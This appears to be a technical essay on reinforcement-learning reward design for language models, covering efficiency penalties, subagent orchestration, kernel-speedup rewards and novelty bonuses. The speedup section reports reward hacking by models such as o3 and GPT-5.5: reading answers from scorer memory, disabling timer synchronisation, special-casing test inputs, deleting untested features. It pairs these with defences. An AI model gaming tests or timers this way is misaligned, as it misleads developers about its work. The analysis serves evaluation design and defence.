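Discounting alone never makes quitting the better choice, since a distant success still earns some reward. With a discount factor of 0.99 per step, the same 30% chance of success after 20 steps is worth 0.25. But discounting shrinks penalties as well as rewards. A failure penalty of 1 counts as 0.90 after 10 steps and 0.55 after 60, so an agent that expects to fail does better by stalling.

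Under standard GRPO, a per-step penalty has the same problems as a length penalty in groups where every rollout succeeds or every rollout fails. Discounting avoids the problem in all-failure groups, because every failure gets a reward of 0 however long it takes. With either method, an agent can reduce its step count by combining several commands into one script. This is useful if each round trip is slow, but it may not reduce computation.

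### Less elapsed time

Elapsed time depends on which parts of the work must wait for others. Suppose a model writes 100 tokens per second and has to research 12 companies, at 5,000 tokens each. Working alone, it writes 60,000 tokens in 600 seconds. If it instead divides the companies among four copies of itself, it writes 2,000 tokens to assign the work, each copy adds a 1,000-token report, and merging the reports uses another 4,000 tokens. The total rises to 70,000 tokens, but the elapsed time falls to 20 + 160 + 40 = 220 seconds. At $10 per million output tokens, the extra text costs $0.10. Ignoring input costs, the split is worthwhile if saving a minute is worth more than about 1.6 cents to the user. DLER's 256 parallel answers are an extreme case of the same trade, since they took less time than one answer from the original model.

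The Kimi Team's *Kimi K2.5* (2026), a technical report on an open model from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, describes how to train a model to divide work this way. One copy of the model, the orchestrator, creates subagents and gives them subtasks. Training updates only the orchestrator and keeps the subagents fixed. The Kimi Team chose this because whether the final answer is correct doesn't show how well each subagent did.

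The orchestrator's reward has three parts:

R = λ₁ × r_parallel + λ₂ × r_finish + r_perf

The first term, r_parallel, rewards the orchestrator for creating subagents, because it may otherwise learn to do everything itself. This reward encourages useless subagents, a problem the Kimi Team calls spurious parallelism, so r_finish rewards the completion of assigned subtasks. The last term, r_perf, scores the result of the whole task. The weights on the first two rewards, λ₁ and λ₂, shrink to zero during training, so only r_perf remains by the end.

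None of these terms measures time. The pressure to finish sooner comes from a limit on critical steps, the longest chain of steps that have to happen one after another:

critical steps = sum over stages of (orchestrator's steps + steps of the slowest subagent)

For example, an orchestrator takes one step to launch three subagents, which need 4, 4 and 22 steps, and then one step to write up the results. That makes 1 + 22 + 1 = 24 critical steps. If it divides the same work evenly, at 10 steps each, the total stays at 32 steps but the critical steps fall to 12. Adding a fourth subagent that spends 10 steps repeating another's work leaves the count at 12, so this measure neither rewards nor penalizes the duplication. A developer who pays for the computation therefore needs a separate penalty on total tokens.

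Completion is a weak test of whether a subtask was useful. *When Sub-Agents Work in Parallel* (2026), a study of coding agents, describes a run in which Kimi Code had 17 subagents investigate the behaviour of a program it was supposed to rebuild, but assigned none of them to write the code. If all 17 finished, a completion reward would have given full credit. The fading weights and the limit on critical steps are probably stronger safeguards, but the evidence doesn't separate their effects. *Reinforcement Learning for LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems through Orchestration Traces* (2026) judges that the public account has too little detail to reproduce the method independently. It also describes r_parallel as a reward for real speedup over serial work, which is a safer design than the reward for creating subagents that the Kimi Team describes.

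On WideSearch, a test of broad information gathering, the swarm reached a given accuracy 3 to 4.5 times faster than a single agent, and its advantage grew as the target accuracy rose from 30% to 70%. Its final accuracy was also higher, at 79.0% compared with 72.7% for the single agent. WideSearch suits parallel work unusually well because agents can look up many items independently. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, the swarm scored 78.4% and a single agent scored 60.6%. A single agent that periodically cleared its context scored 74.9%, so much of the swarm's gain on BrowseComp may come from keeping each agent's context short.

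More parallel work doesn't guarantee more time saved. *SwarmBench* (2026) compared models as orchestrators and found that K2.5 kept the most subagents running at once, while Gemini 3 Flash saved the most time with a moderate number. *SwarmBench* measures time saved as the ratio of the time the work would take in series to the time it actually took. This ratio would be a poor reward if the serial time includes every subagent's work. For example, three useful ten-minute subtasks run in parallel give a ratio of 3. Adding seven useless ones raises it to 10, but the user still waits ten minutes. It would be fairer to compare the actual time with the time a competent single agent needs for the same task.

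### Faster programs

When a model's output is a program, the natural reward is its speedup, the running time of a reference program divided by that of the new one. Most of the published work concerns GPU kernels, the small programs that run calculations on graphics processors. Speedup measurements are unusually easy to manipulate because the model's code runs on the machine that scores it.

In February 2025, the Japanese company Sakana AI announced the AI CUDA Engineer, which used language models and evolutionary search to write kernels. Sakana claimed the kernels ran 10 to 100 times faster than ordinary code in PyTorch, the standard software library for building AI models. Hackster's *Sakana AI Claims Its "AI CUDA Engineer" Can Deliver 10-100× Performance Gains* (2025) reports that outsiders could not verify the speedups, and that Sakana then admitted its system had found a memory exploit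 in the evaluation code that let kernels avoid the correctness check in a number of cases. According to All Global News' *Sakana AI Training Claims Walked Back*, Sakana strengthened its evaluation and said it would revise its claims. The system found the exploit by searching for high-scoring programs, without training a model, but reinforcement learning on the same score would have reinforced the exploit.

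METR, an organization that tests frontier models, documented similar behaviour in OpenAI's o3 in *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025). In one case, o3 had to write a fast kernel, but its program returned the correct answer it found in the scoring software's memory. The program also disabled the instruction that makes the timer wait for the graphics processor to finish, so it appeared to take almost no time.

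METR found that o3 hacked the reward in 6 of 24 runs on a kernel task and in all 21 runs on a task about speeding up a training script, where it computed the result beforehand and stored it. On a broader set of software tasks, it did so in 8 of 1,087 runs. METR suggests that the first two tasks were easier to exploit because o3 could see the whole scoring function, though they may also have been harder. Instructions did little to prevent cheating on the training-script task. o3 planned to cheat in 80% of 20 attempts with the original prompt. The rate was still 80% when it was asked not to cheat, and 95% when it was asked to use only methods the designer probably intended. METR reviews suspicious runs by hand and excludes successful hacks from its capability scores.

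These rates come from tests that gave o3 no reward, so they are only indirect evidence about training. *Fine-Tuning GPT-5 for GPU Kernel Generation* (2026) reports that during reinforcement learning, some programs called the existing PyTorch operation, while others defined a custom kernel but never ran it or ignored its result. In response, the researchers added an automatic check of which code could actually run and a language model to judge each program.

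Under GRPO, even a rare hack can have a large influence on training. If fifteen correct kernels in a group have a speedup of about 1 and a sixteenth uses a hack to get a false speedup of 374, the hacked kernel gets an advantage of +3.87 and each correct kernel gets −0.26.

### What the newer benchmarks found

*KernelBench-Verified* (Zhang, Yu and colleagues, 2026) retested seven frontier models on KernelBench, a set of 250 kernel problems. One problem asked for a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. GPT-5.5 wrote a kernel that returned the input unchanged whenever its shape matched the test input. The standard test contained no negative numbers, so the kernel passed, with a reported speedup of 374 times.

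Zhang and colleagues added hidden tests that tripled the inputs, shrank them to a hundredth or reversed their signs. They also switched on a standard PyTorch setting that speeds up matrix multiplication on modern graphics processors. GPT-5.5 had the best results of the seven models, but its average speedup fell from 1.43 to 0.88, so its kernels were slower than PyTorch.

Most of that drop was due to the weak baseline rather than cheating. On problems that combine several operations, the PyTorch setting alone cut GPT-5.5's speedup from 1.67 to 0.88, and the hidden tests lowered it only to 0.85. The hidden tests had a larger effect on single operations, where they cut the speedup from 1.37 to 1.17 before the stronger baseline brought it to 0.90. Each model had five attempts per problem without feedback, so the results don't show what a model could do by testing and revising its code.

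In *SOL-ExecBench*, NVIDIA researchers Lin, Modi and colleagues (2026) saw more varied attacks when they let agents revise kernels over several rounds. They flagged 14.5% of the agents' submissions for reward hacking. Some moved work outside the timed period, some saved an answer during the correctness check and returned it during the timed runs, and some replaced the timing function.

Models also cheat when optimizing ordinary software. *GSO*, a benchmark in which models speed up real codebases, uses GPT-5 to judge whether a change is a hack. *Hungry Hungry Reward Hackers and How We Catch Them* reports that the judge classified an average of 30% of attempts as hacks, and that 18% of attempts were hacks that passed the correctness tests. When GSO required at least 95% of a human expert's speedup, the rate fell to 1–5%. In one case, a Gemini model made a library faster by deleting a feature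 that the tests didn't cover.

Some of these verdicts are debatable. The judge also counted GPT-5's replacement of an exponential function with a table of 65,536 stored results, one for every possible half-precision number. Other inputs still went to the original function. The change bypassed the library's normal structure and helped only a narrow case, but it didn't fake the time. A developer has to decide beforehand whether to allow such specialisation, because the reward can't determine this.

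### Measuring time safely

The attacks suggest the following defences:

| Attack | Defence |
|---|---|
| Work continues after the timer stops | Wait for all work to finish, and block extra threads and processing queues |
| The program stores an answer and returns it later | Use new inputs and memory addresses in every timed run, and check those outputs |
| The program alters the timer or the checker | Run both in a separate process that the program cannot reach |
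| The program works only on the test data | Keep hidden inputs with different signs and sizes |
| The program uses less precise arithmetic than the task allows | Tighten the limits on numerical error |

Process isolation has to protect the timer and the accuracy test as well as later submissions. Lin and colleagues run every submission in its own process so that it can't affect later ones, and also check that the timing functions are unaltered. *RealisticTritonBench* (2026) goes further by keeping the timer and the accuracy test in processes that the generated kernel can't reach. A timer outside the program's process also counts the time spent passing data between processes, so the timed job should be long enough to make that overhead negligible.

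A physical limit can catch attacks that nobody anticipated. Lin and colleagues calculate the shortest time the hardware could need, T_min, from the amount of arithmetic and the data the program must move. Their score for a correct kernel with running time T is

S = 1 / (1 + (T − T_min) / (T_base − T_min))

where T_base is the time of an already optimised program. If T_base is 100 microseconds and T_min is 50, a kernel that takes 100 scores 0.5 and one that takes 75 scores 0.67. A measured time of 25 is below the limit, so they inspect the kernel instead of rewarding it. It may not be a hack, since the calculation ignores shortcuts that depend on the values in the data. The score also can't exceed 1 for any possible time, whereas a raw speedup has no ceiling.

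Hardware noise can also distort timings. Graphics processors change speed with temperature and load, and data left in the cache, a small, fast memory, can make a second run quicker than the first. Lin and colleagues therefore fix the processor's clock speed, run one test at a time on each processor and clear its cache before every timed run. They discard 10 warm-up runs, then average 50 timed runs in each of three trials. Alternating runs of the reference program and the new one also helps, because any drift in processor speed then affects both.

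Averaging repeated timings doesn't solve the problem of measurement noise under standard GRPO. Suppose all sixteen programs in a group are equally fast and the measurement error has a standard deviation of 3%. The luckiest program will look about 5% faster than average and get an advantage of about +1.8. If averaging cuts the error to 0.4%, the luckiest program will still get about +1.8, because GRPO divides by the group's standard deviation. The developer can either measure the same program repeatedly to find the size of the noise and treat smaller differences as ties, or leave out the division.

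When a check catches a program cheating, the program shouldn't earn a speed reward. *MusaCoder* (2026) records cheating separately from crashes and wrong answers, so a developer can see whether cheating is becoming more common. METR recommends fixing the flaw in the scoring code rather than penalising the model whenever a monitor detects cheating, since the penalty could teach the model to cheat in ways the monitor misses.

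The final measurement should cover the whole application, because a faster kernel can still make the application as a whole worse. In the KernelBench retest, 28% of GPT-5.5's correct kernels used more peak memory than PyTorch, which could make a program run out of memory before it finishes.

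## Measuring the novelty of reasoning

RLVR can reinforce only what the policy samples. If a model finds a particular proof once in 1,000 attempts, a group of 16 rollouts has a 1.6% chance of containing it.

Common solutions also crowd out rare ones. Suppose eight of sixteen rollouts are correct, seven by algebra and one by geometry. GRPO gives each correct rollout an advantage of +1, so the update reinforces algebra seven times and geometry once. Algebra's share of the correct solutions tends to grow, and later groups may contain no geometry, even though both methods earn the same reward.

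Researchers track this narrowing with entropy, a measure of how widely the policy spreads its probability over the next token:

H = −Σ π(v) log π(v)

Here π(v) is the probability of token v, and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary. An even choice between two tokens has an entropy of 0.69, and a 99-to-1 choice has 0.06. In entropy collapse, the average entropy falls close to zero during training. DLER countered this with a higher clipping limit. Some entropy can remain even when the reasoning doesn't vary, because a policy that solves every problem the same way can still vary its wording, such as between "so" and "therefore".

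A model that repeats itself across samples may still be able to produce alternatives. Puri, Damani and colleagues (2026), in *Reaching Beyond the Mode*, used RLVR to train Qwen3-8B to give one diagnosis for medical cases with several plausible ones. When they sampled three responses per case, 62% of the diagnoses were distinct, compared with 99% when they asked the same model for three diagnoses in one response.

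### Coverage over many attempts

Sampling many answers to each problem gives a more direct measure of narrowing. For a problem that the model solves with probability p, pass@k is 1 − (1 − p)^k. In this invented example, training raises average accuracy but makes one of two problems unsolvable:

| | Solves problem A | Solves problem B | Average pass@1 | Average pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 10% | 10% | 10% | 97% |
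| After training | 90% | 0% | 45% | 50% |

To estimate pass@k from n rollouts, c of them correct, evaluators use

pass@k = 1 − C(n − c, k) / C(n, k)

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k rollouts from n. With two correct rollouts in 32, pass@8 is 44%. When k equals n, a problem counts as solved if any rollout is correct, which makes the result sensitive to luck. A model that solves a problem once in 32 attempts on average will miss it in 36% of sets of 32.

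### Sharpening or new reasoning

Since 2025, researchers have disagreed about whether RLVR teaches a model new reasoning or only makes its existing solutions more reliable, an effect called sharpening. Tuyls, Foster and colleagues (2025), in *Representation-Based Exploration for Language Models*, found evidence of sharpening. They trained Qwen-2.5-7B-Instruct with GRPO and sampled up to 256 answers per problem. The trained model beat the original when both had a few attempts, but the original solved more problems when both had many. They cite Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025) for the same pattern. They also measured how probable each model's answers were under the original model. The trained model's answers to MATH problems were more probable than the original's own, as one would expect if training had mainly amplified the solutions the original was already most likely to produce.

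Maniparambil, Karuvally and colleagues (2026) argue in *When RL Suppresses Its Own Vocabulary* that reinforcement learning can expand the set of problems a model can solve. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model only on logic puzzles, then tested it on OlymMATH-Hard, which has 100 difficult competition problems. Reinforcement learning without a novelty bonus raised pass@32 from 23% to 29%, while pass@1 barely moved, from 2.7% to 2.8%. Sharpening should instead raise pass@1 and barely change pass@32. But by a count in their appendix, the model solved only 13 problems both before and after this training, so it gained about 16 and lost about 10. With 32 attempts per problem, much of that turnover could be luck.

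The two results are compatible because Tuyls and colleagues trained on mathematics that the original model could often solve already, whereas the puzzle-trained model was trained on problems that it could almost never solve beforehand. The two sides also need to agree on what counts as new. A language model gives every sequence of tokens some probability, however small, so in the strictest sense training never creates a solution that the original model could not have produced. But if training raises a problem's solve rate from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 20, the chance of solving it in 32 attempts goes from 0.03% to 81%, which is a new ability for a user who can make 32 attempts. Pass@k at large k can also overstate the original model's reasoning ability, because it counts correct answers reached by bad reasoning or a lucky guess.

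### Novel compared with what?

A novelty bonus rewards a rollout for being different, so the designer has to choose what it should differ from. *On Advantage Estimates for Max@K Policy Gradients* (2026) lists RLVR methods that make this comparison in several ways, from counting final answers to using the model's hidden states.

The oldest approach counts visits. A typical bonus is

bonus = β / √N

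where N is the number of times training has reached the same state and β sets the size. The first visit earns β, the fourth earns half as much and the hundredth a tenth. This works in a maze, but two chains of thought of 1,000 tokens are almost never identical, so every count would stay at 1. The designer has to count something coarser, such as final answers. Those counts encourage a model to try other answers on a hard problem, but they can't distinguish two methods that reach the same answer.

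Curiosity methods replace the count with prediction error. A small network learns to predict something about each rollout, and its error is large on unfamiliar input. Random network distillation, which Burda and colleagues introduced in 2018, asks the network to predict the output of a second network with random, fixed weights:

bonus = ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖²

The input is x, f is the fixed network, and f̂ is the network that learns. Suppose f outputs (0.4, −0.2) for a rollout and f̂ predicts (0.1, 0.2). The bonus is 0.3² + 0.4² = 0.25. After f̂ has trained on similar rollouts, it might predict (0.38, −0.17), and the bonus falls to 0.0013. The comparison set is everything f̂ has trained on, and which rollouts count as similar depends on how the designer represents x.

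*Large Language Models Explore by Latent Distilling* (Zeng, Lu and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea inside the language model. A small network uses the model's hidden state after the first layer to predict its last-layer hidden state (the numbers from which the model computes the next token). The small network learns from all the responses the model is writing in parallel. Where the prediction fails, the method raises the probability of tokens that the small network didn't predict, which steers each response away from patterns the others have already used. The method changes how the model samples answers without training it, but a developer could use the prediction error as a training bonus.

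Surprisal, the negative natural log of a token's probability, needs no extra network. A token with a probability of 50% has a surprisal of 0.69, and one with a probability of 5% has a surprisal of 3.0. If the probabilities come from the current policy, a solution becomes less surprising as the policy learns it, but Maniparambil and colleagues object that this makes the target drift throughout training. A frozen reference model keeps the measure fixed, but a solution can then keep its high score even after the policy starts repeating it.

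Another option is to compare each rollout with others on the same problem. Hu, Jia and colleagues (2026), in *ExTra*, pass each response through an embedding model, which turns text into a list of numbers so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. Their measure is

novelty = 1 − (highest cosine similarity to any comparison response)

The measure compares each response with the rest of its group and the six most recent correct responses to the same problem. It uses cosine similarity, which is 1 for two lists of numbers that point in the same direction. Novelty is 1 minus the highest similarity, so one near-copy is enough to make a response unoriginal. For example, a response with similarities of 0.95, 0.70 and 0.60 to three others has a novelty of 0.05.

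Tuyls and colleagues use the model's own hidden states and look for directions that few rollouts in the group share. They average the last-layer states over all the tokens in a rollout, then compress the result to 512 numbers, giving a vector h. The novelty of rollout i is its leverage score:

novelty = hᵢᵀ M⁻¹ hᵢ, where M = λI + Σ hⱼhⱼᵀ

The sum runs over the whole group, I is the identity matrix and λ is a small positive constant. For example, if the first three of four rollouts have the vector (1, 0), the fourth has (0, 1), and λ is 0.1, then M has 3.1 and 1.1 on its diagonal and zeros elsewhere. The first three rollouts each score 1/3.1 ≈ 0.32, and the fourth scores 1/1.1 ≈ 0.91. With 512 dimensions and only a few rollouts, λ must be chosen carefully, because a tiny λ makes almost every rollout score close to 1.

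When Tuyls and colleagues added this score to the GRPO reward, the trained model matched or exceeded the original model's coverage at large k. On AIME 2024, it solved as many problems with 80 attempts per problem as the model trained with GRPO alone did with 256. Its answers were also less probable under the original model. This suggests that training did more than sharpen the original model's distribution, although odd wording would also lower the probability.

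### Surprise under a frozen model

Maniparambil and colleagues tested whether a surprisal bonus improves transfer from puzzles to mathematics. They started from OLMo3-7B-Instruct-SFT, an open model with no previous reinforcement learning. They fine-tuned it on correct puzzle solutions from a DeepSeek model, then ran GSPO on four kinds of puzzle with eight rollouts per problem. Neither stage included any mathematics problems. A frozen copy of the fine-tuned model served as the reference, and the bonus took four steps:

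1. Compute the surprisal of every token in each correct rollout under the reference model.
2. Average the 100 most surprising tokens to get a score for the rollout.
3. Subtract the mean score of the correct rollouts on that problem, divide by their standard deviation, and limit the result to between −2 and 2.
4. Multiply by 0.1 and add the result to the reward.

Suppose three correct rollouts have scores of 2.0, 2.2 and 3.0, and a correct answer earns 1 before the bonus. The mean is 2.4 and the standard deviation is 0.43:

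| Average surprisal | Standardised score | Reward |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | −0.93 | 0.91 |
| 2.2 | −0.46 | 0.95 |
| 3.0 | +1.39 | 1.14 |

A wrong rollout with an average surprisal of 5.0 gets no bonus and doesn't affect the mean. The bonuses sum to zero unless the limit clips one, so the more familiar correct solutions together lose as much reward as the unusual one gains.

Maniparambil and colleagues chose the top 100 tokens because most tokens in a 25,000-token rollout are predictable whatever the method. Among rollouts on the same puzzle, the average over all tokens had a standard deviation of only 0.024, compared with 0.276 for the top 100. The third step divides by the standard deviation, so the bonus would be about the same size with either average, although they argue that a full average would shrink it to about 0.005. The better reason to use the top 100 is that they are more likely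 to include the points where solutions diverge.

The results on mathematics were:

| Model | OlymMATH-Hard pass@1 | OlymMATH-Hard pass@32 | AIME 2025 pass@1 | AIME 2025 pass@32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.5% | 16.0% | 9.4% | 34.0% |
| After fine-tuning on puzzles | 2.7% | 23.0% | 27.0% | 73.1% |
| Plus reinforcement learning | 2.8% | 29.0% | 29.6% | 75.4% |
| Plus reinforcement learning with the bonus | 3.2% | 36.0% | 28.5% | 76.7% |

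The 7-point gain from the bonus on OlymMATH-Hard is uncertain. The model trained with the bonus solved 16 problems that the other reinforcement learning run missed, and missed 9 that the other run solved. If a coin toss decided which run solved each of those 25 problems, a split at least this uneven would occur about 23% of the time. Maniparambil and colleagues also report each run's best checkpoint on this test, which inflates both scores. On the puzzles themselves, average accuracy was lower with the bonus (57%) than without it (64%), mostly because accuracy on one puzzle type, Bridges, fell from 79.5% to 46.0%.

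The effect on reasoning style is clearer. Maniparambil and colleagues trained a classifier to label short stretches of each chain of thought. On OlymMATH-Hard, reinforcement learning without the bonus cut tentative hypotheses from 2.0 to 0.6 per response and backtracking from 0.41 to 0.08. With the bonus, the figures were 1.2 and 0.41.

They attribute the additional solved problems to this recovered ability to abandon a failing approach, but their counts only partly support this. On the 16 problems that only the bonus model solved, 3 of its 24 correct responses contained the combinations of hypothesis and backtracking that they looked for, compared with 8 of 488 wrong responses. The combinations were more common in correct responses, but most correct responses didn't contain one.

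Before the full run, which took about 560 GPU-hours, the team compared the bonus with other ways to keep outputs diverse. These pilots used two puzzles and a limit of 12,000 tokens:

| Pilot | Best OlymMATH-Hard pass@32 | Course of training |
|---|---|---|
| Frozen-reference bonus | 28.0% | Stable through step 20 |
| Direct bonus for entropy | 28.0% | Peaked at step 5, then declined |
| Entropy added to the advantage | 17.0% | Collapsed |
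| The same, with a penalty for drifting from the starting model | 14.0% | Collapsed |

The last two pilots finished below the 23% that the model scored before reinforcement learning. At its best, the direct entropy bonus matched the frozen-reference bonus, so the argument for the frozen-reference bonus was its stability. Every pilot in the published comparison included a diversity term, so the comparison can't show whether either bonus helped at that scale.

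### ExTra on a smaller model

Hu and colleagues tested their embedding bonus on Qwen3-1.7B, with six rollouts per problem and 250 training steps on mathematics. They give the bonus only to correct responses and add it to the advantage after GRPO's normalisation. ExTra also has a second mechanism, for problems on which all six rollouts fail. It finds the partial solution that the model wrote with the lowest average entropy, and a later batch asks the policy to continue from there. The table gives averages over six mathematics test sets:

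| Training | pass@1 | pass@16 |
|---|---|---|
| GRPO | 47.1% | 66.4% |
| Restarts only | 48.0% | 65.2% |
| Embedding novelty only | 51.1% | 70.6% |
| Restarts and embedding novelty | 52.0% | 73.2% |
| Restarts and new four-token sequences | 51.0% | 68.2% |
| Restarts and surprisal under the policy | 49.4% | 67.9% |

The novelty bonus produced most of the improvement in pass@1. Restarts alone slightly reduced pass@16, but adding them to the bonus raised it by another 2.6 points. Hu and colleagues suggest that a more varied pool of partial solutions gives the restarts better starting points. The largest gain in pass@16 was 20 points on AIME 2024, or six of 30 problems. On a second model, Nemotron-1.5B, the full method added 1.0 point to pass@1 and 2.6 to pass@16.

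The weight on novelty strongly affected the result. Halving it reduced pass@1 to 48.2%, barely above restarts alone, and multiplying it by five reduced it to 41.6%, well below GRPO. Restarts and embedding novelty together also added 328 seconds to each training step. Replacing the embeddings with four-token sequences reduced the added time to 164 seconds.

### Telling a new method from new wording

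Surprisal and counts of token sequences mostly measure wording. If a model writes its usual proof in unusual notation, both scores rise. Embeddings and hidden states come closer to measuring the reasoning method, since paraphrases tend to have similar representations, but they can still vary with tone, language or incoherence.

ExTra's comparison fits this distinction. Rewarding new four-token sequences gave almost the same pass@1 as rewarding embedding distance, but 5 points less on pass@16, where varied solution methods should help most. This evidence is indirect, because a bonus can raise accuracy for other reasons. Hu and colleagues also measured diversity directly and found that ExTra's responses were more spread out in meaning than GRPO's. However, they used embeddings from the same MiniLM-L6 model family that supplied the training reward, so the result partly shows that the policy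 learned to increase its reward. An independent embedding model would be a better check. The version used in training, all-MiniLM-L6-v2, also cuts off input after 256 word pieces by default, so a developer who copies the method should make sure that the embedding covers the whole chain of thought.

Tuyls and colleagues found a way to test a novelty measure before using it in training. They sampled a large pool of answers, used the leverage score to select a varied subset without using information about which answers were correct, and counted how many they had to check before finding a correct one. With Qwen-2.5-14B-Instruct, the score cut the number of checks by about half on four test sets, compared with random selection. With the weakest models, it gave no benefit or made the search longer. It also failed on answers sampled at high temperature, a setting that makes unlikely tokens more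 common. Tuyls and colleagues suspect that these answers looked novel because they were incoherent.

A developer can compare the structure of programs. Puri and colleagues count two programs as different only if their syntax trees differ, so changes to spacing and comments don't count. Three programs from their RLVR-trained model had 2.1 distinct trees on average. When they trained the model to write three programs in one response, the average rose to 3.0. Different trees can still implement the same algorithm, so this check overstates the variety of methods.

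Mathematical arguments have no equivalent of a syntax tree, but a small set of hand-checked examples can serve the same purpose. For each problem, the developer collects a solution, a paraphrase of it and a solution that uses a different method. A measure of how novel a method is should score the second solution higher than the paraphrase. If it often ranks the paraphrase higher, the policy will learn to earn the bonus by rewording its answers.

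### Paying for learning instead of surprise

All the measures so far pay for unfamiliarity. Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed paying for learning instead, in work that he summarised in *Formal Theory of Creativity, Fun, and Intrinsic Motivation* (2010). A predictor that assigns high probability to a text can also compress it into few bits, so learning shows up as a shorter description of the same data:

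reward = bits needed before learning − bits needed after learning

Suppose a predictor meets three kinds of text and updates itself on each:

| Text | Bits before | Bits after | Reward for progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| A familiar solution | 200 | 200 | 0 |
| Random digits | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 |
| An unfamiliar method with a regular structure | 600 | 450 | 150 |

A surprisal bonus would reward random digits the most. A compression-progress bonus gives them no reward, because they contain no pattern for the predictor to learn. It does reward an unfamiliar method, but that reward fades once the predictor has learned the method, so the policy has to find something else.

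The calculation has to rule out memorisation, since a network that stores the random digits would appear to have made progress. Schmidhuber's theory does this by counting the predictor's size as part of the description. For a reasoning model, a practical substitute would be to update a small predictor on one correct rollout and measure how much better it predicts other correct solutions. This takes much more compute than measuring surprisal under a frozen model, because every rollout needs an extra training step and two rounds of scoring.

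Compression progress doesn't measure correctness either. A mistaken method can be as regular as a sound one, and a predictor would make progress on both. *Rubric Curriculum RL* (Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues, 2026), a paper on training models on creative writing and health questions, cites Schmidhuber for a definition of creativity that requires usefulness as well as novelty. In RLVR, the checking program can test for usefulness.

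## Adding a novelty bonus without rewarding noise

A bonus for unfamiliar reasoning can also reward nonsense, which is unfamiliar too. Researchers call this the noisy-TV problem, after a thought experiment about an agent that earns reward whenever it fails to predict what it sees. The agent can keep earning reward by watching television static, which it can never predict.

In *Large-Scale Study of Curiosity-Driven Learning*, Burda, Edwards and colleagues (2018) tested a bonus for prediction error in a virtual maze of nine rooms. With a reward only for reaching the goal, their agent never found it. With the bonus added, it usually learned to reach the goal every time. They then put a TV in the maze and gave the agent an action that changed the channel at random. Learning slowed drastically, although some agents still learned to reach the goal consistently.

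The prediction error for a new room falls as the predictor learns the room, but the error for a TV that changes channels at random doesn't. If the TV has 1,000 equally likely channels, even a perfect predictor has a surprisal of ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 nats at every change.

*Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) lists four sources of prediction error: too few similar training examples, randomness in the prediction target, a predictor that lacks information or capacity, and training that fails to find the best predictor. Only the first indicates novelty. Random network distillation removes the second and third because its target is a fixed function of the input.

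Noise in the input can still distort the bonus. *Curiosity-Critic* (2026) tested this in a 30-by-30 grid, half of which showed fresh random images. After 35,000 steps, the agent's model of the predictable half had an average error of 2.2 when random network distillation took the agent's position as input, and 6.8 when it took the images. Each random image was new to the predictor, so the images kept earning a bonus.

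Random text does the same for a language model. A policy that picks each token uniformly at random from a vocabulary of 150,000 has a surprisal of 11.9 nats per token, and no amount of training can make those choices predictable. *How to Stay Curious while Avoiding Noisy TVs using Aleatoric Uncertainty Estimation* (2021) describes a harder version of the problem, in which the agent has a remote control for the TV. A language model always has this kind of control, because it writes the text that the bonus scores.

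The first remedy, from 1991, was to reward a fall in prediction error, as compression progress does. This takes a lot of compute for long chains of thought, so most of the methods below use safeguards that need less.

### Pay only correct rollouts

The simplest safeguard is to give wrong rollouts no bonus:

R = correct × (1 + w × novelty)

Suppose all four rollouts on a problem are wrong, with novelty scores of 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.9, and the last is gibberish. If every rollout can earn the bonus, standard GRPO gives the gibberish an advantage of +1.73 for any positive novelty weight w. If only correct rollouts can earn it, all four get an advantage of 0 and the group has no effect.

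Punjwani and Goldblum (2026), in *Decoupling Exploration from Optimization in RLVR*, report that giving every rollout a novelty bonus made training unstable, because the model could raise its reward with "novel garbage". They give no figures for those runs. *Diversity-Incentivized Exploration for Versatile Reasoning* (2025) gives the bonus only to correct answers, because diversity is much easier to achieve than correctness on hard problems. *What Broke & Why* describes a similar fault in a training run that had separate rewards for the model's behaviour. The total reward was still rising at step 1,302 while accuracy fell. Its author argues that changing the reward weights would only move the problem elsewhere, and gives the behaviour rewards only when the answer is correct.

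*Post-training Large Language Models for Diverse High-Quality Responses* (2025) found that a model can exploit the rule by answering correctly and then appending random text. The rule also doesn't help on problems where every rollout fails, so ExTra adds restarts from partial solutions.

Correct-only bonuses also depend on a reliable checker. When a trained reward model replaces the checker, it is most likely to misjudge unusual answers. In *From Curiosity to Caution*, Yu, Wu and Block (2026) sampled up to 512 answers to each GSM8K problem from Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct and used a reward model to choose one. Accuracy peaked at 79.3% and then fell to 71.5% with all 512, because a larger pool contains more odd answers with undeserved high scores. Subtracting a penalty for prediction error from the scores raised accuracy with all 512 to 81.1%. A curiosity bonus adds the same kind of term that this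 method subtracts. The experiment did not train the model that wrote the answers, but it suggests that a novelty bonus is riskier without a checking program.

### Cap the bonus

A cap stops a very strange rollout from earning an enormous bonus. Dai, Song and colleagues (2025), in *CDE* (short for Curiosity-Driven Exploration), use

R = r + ω × min(|r|/κ, α × S)

where r is 1 for a correct answer and −1 for a wrong one, and S is the average surprisal per token under the current policy. They set κ to 3, which limits the bonus to a third of the correctness reward, and α to 1. The weight ω changes during training. With ω at 1, four rollouts would score as follows:

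| Rollout | Average surprisal | Bonus | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, familiar | 0.1 | 0.10 | 1.10 |
| Correct, unusual | 0.3 | 0.30 | 1.30 |
| Wrong, familiar | 0.1 | 0.10 | −0.90 |
| Wrong, random text | 11.9 | 0.33 | −0.67 |

Without the cap, the random text would earn 10.9, far more than either correct answer.

CDE deliberately gives wrong answers a bonus too. A confident mistake has low surprisal, so it gets the smallest bonus and the lowest reward. Dai and colleagues found that under plain GRPO, the model gradually became as confident in its wrong answers as in its correct ones. With the bonus, it stayed more confident in its correct answers than in its wrong ones throughout training.

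The cap gives less protection when every rollout is wrong. If three wrong rollouts have average surprisals of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, and a fourth is random text with 11.9, their rewards run from −0.90 to −0.67. GRPO's division by the standard deviation magnifies these small gaps and gives the random text an advantage of +1.10. A developer can avoid this by scoring wrong answers 0 instead of −1. The cap |r|/κ is then 0 for wrong answers, so only correct answers can earn the bonus, but confident and hesitant mistakes get the same reward.

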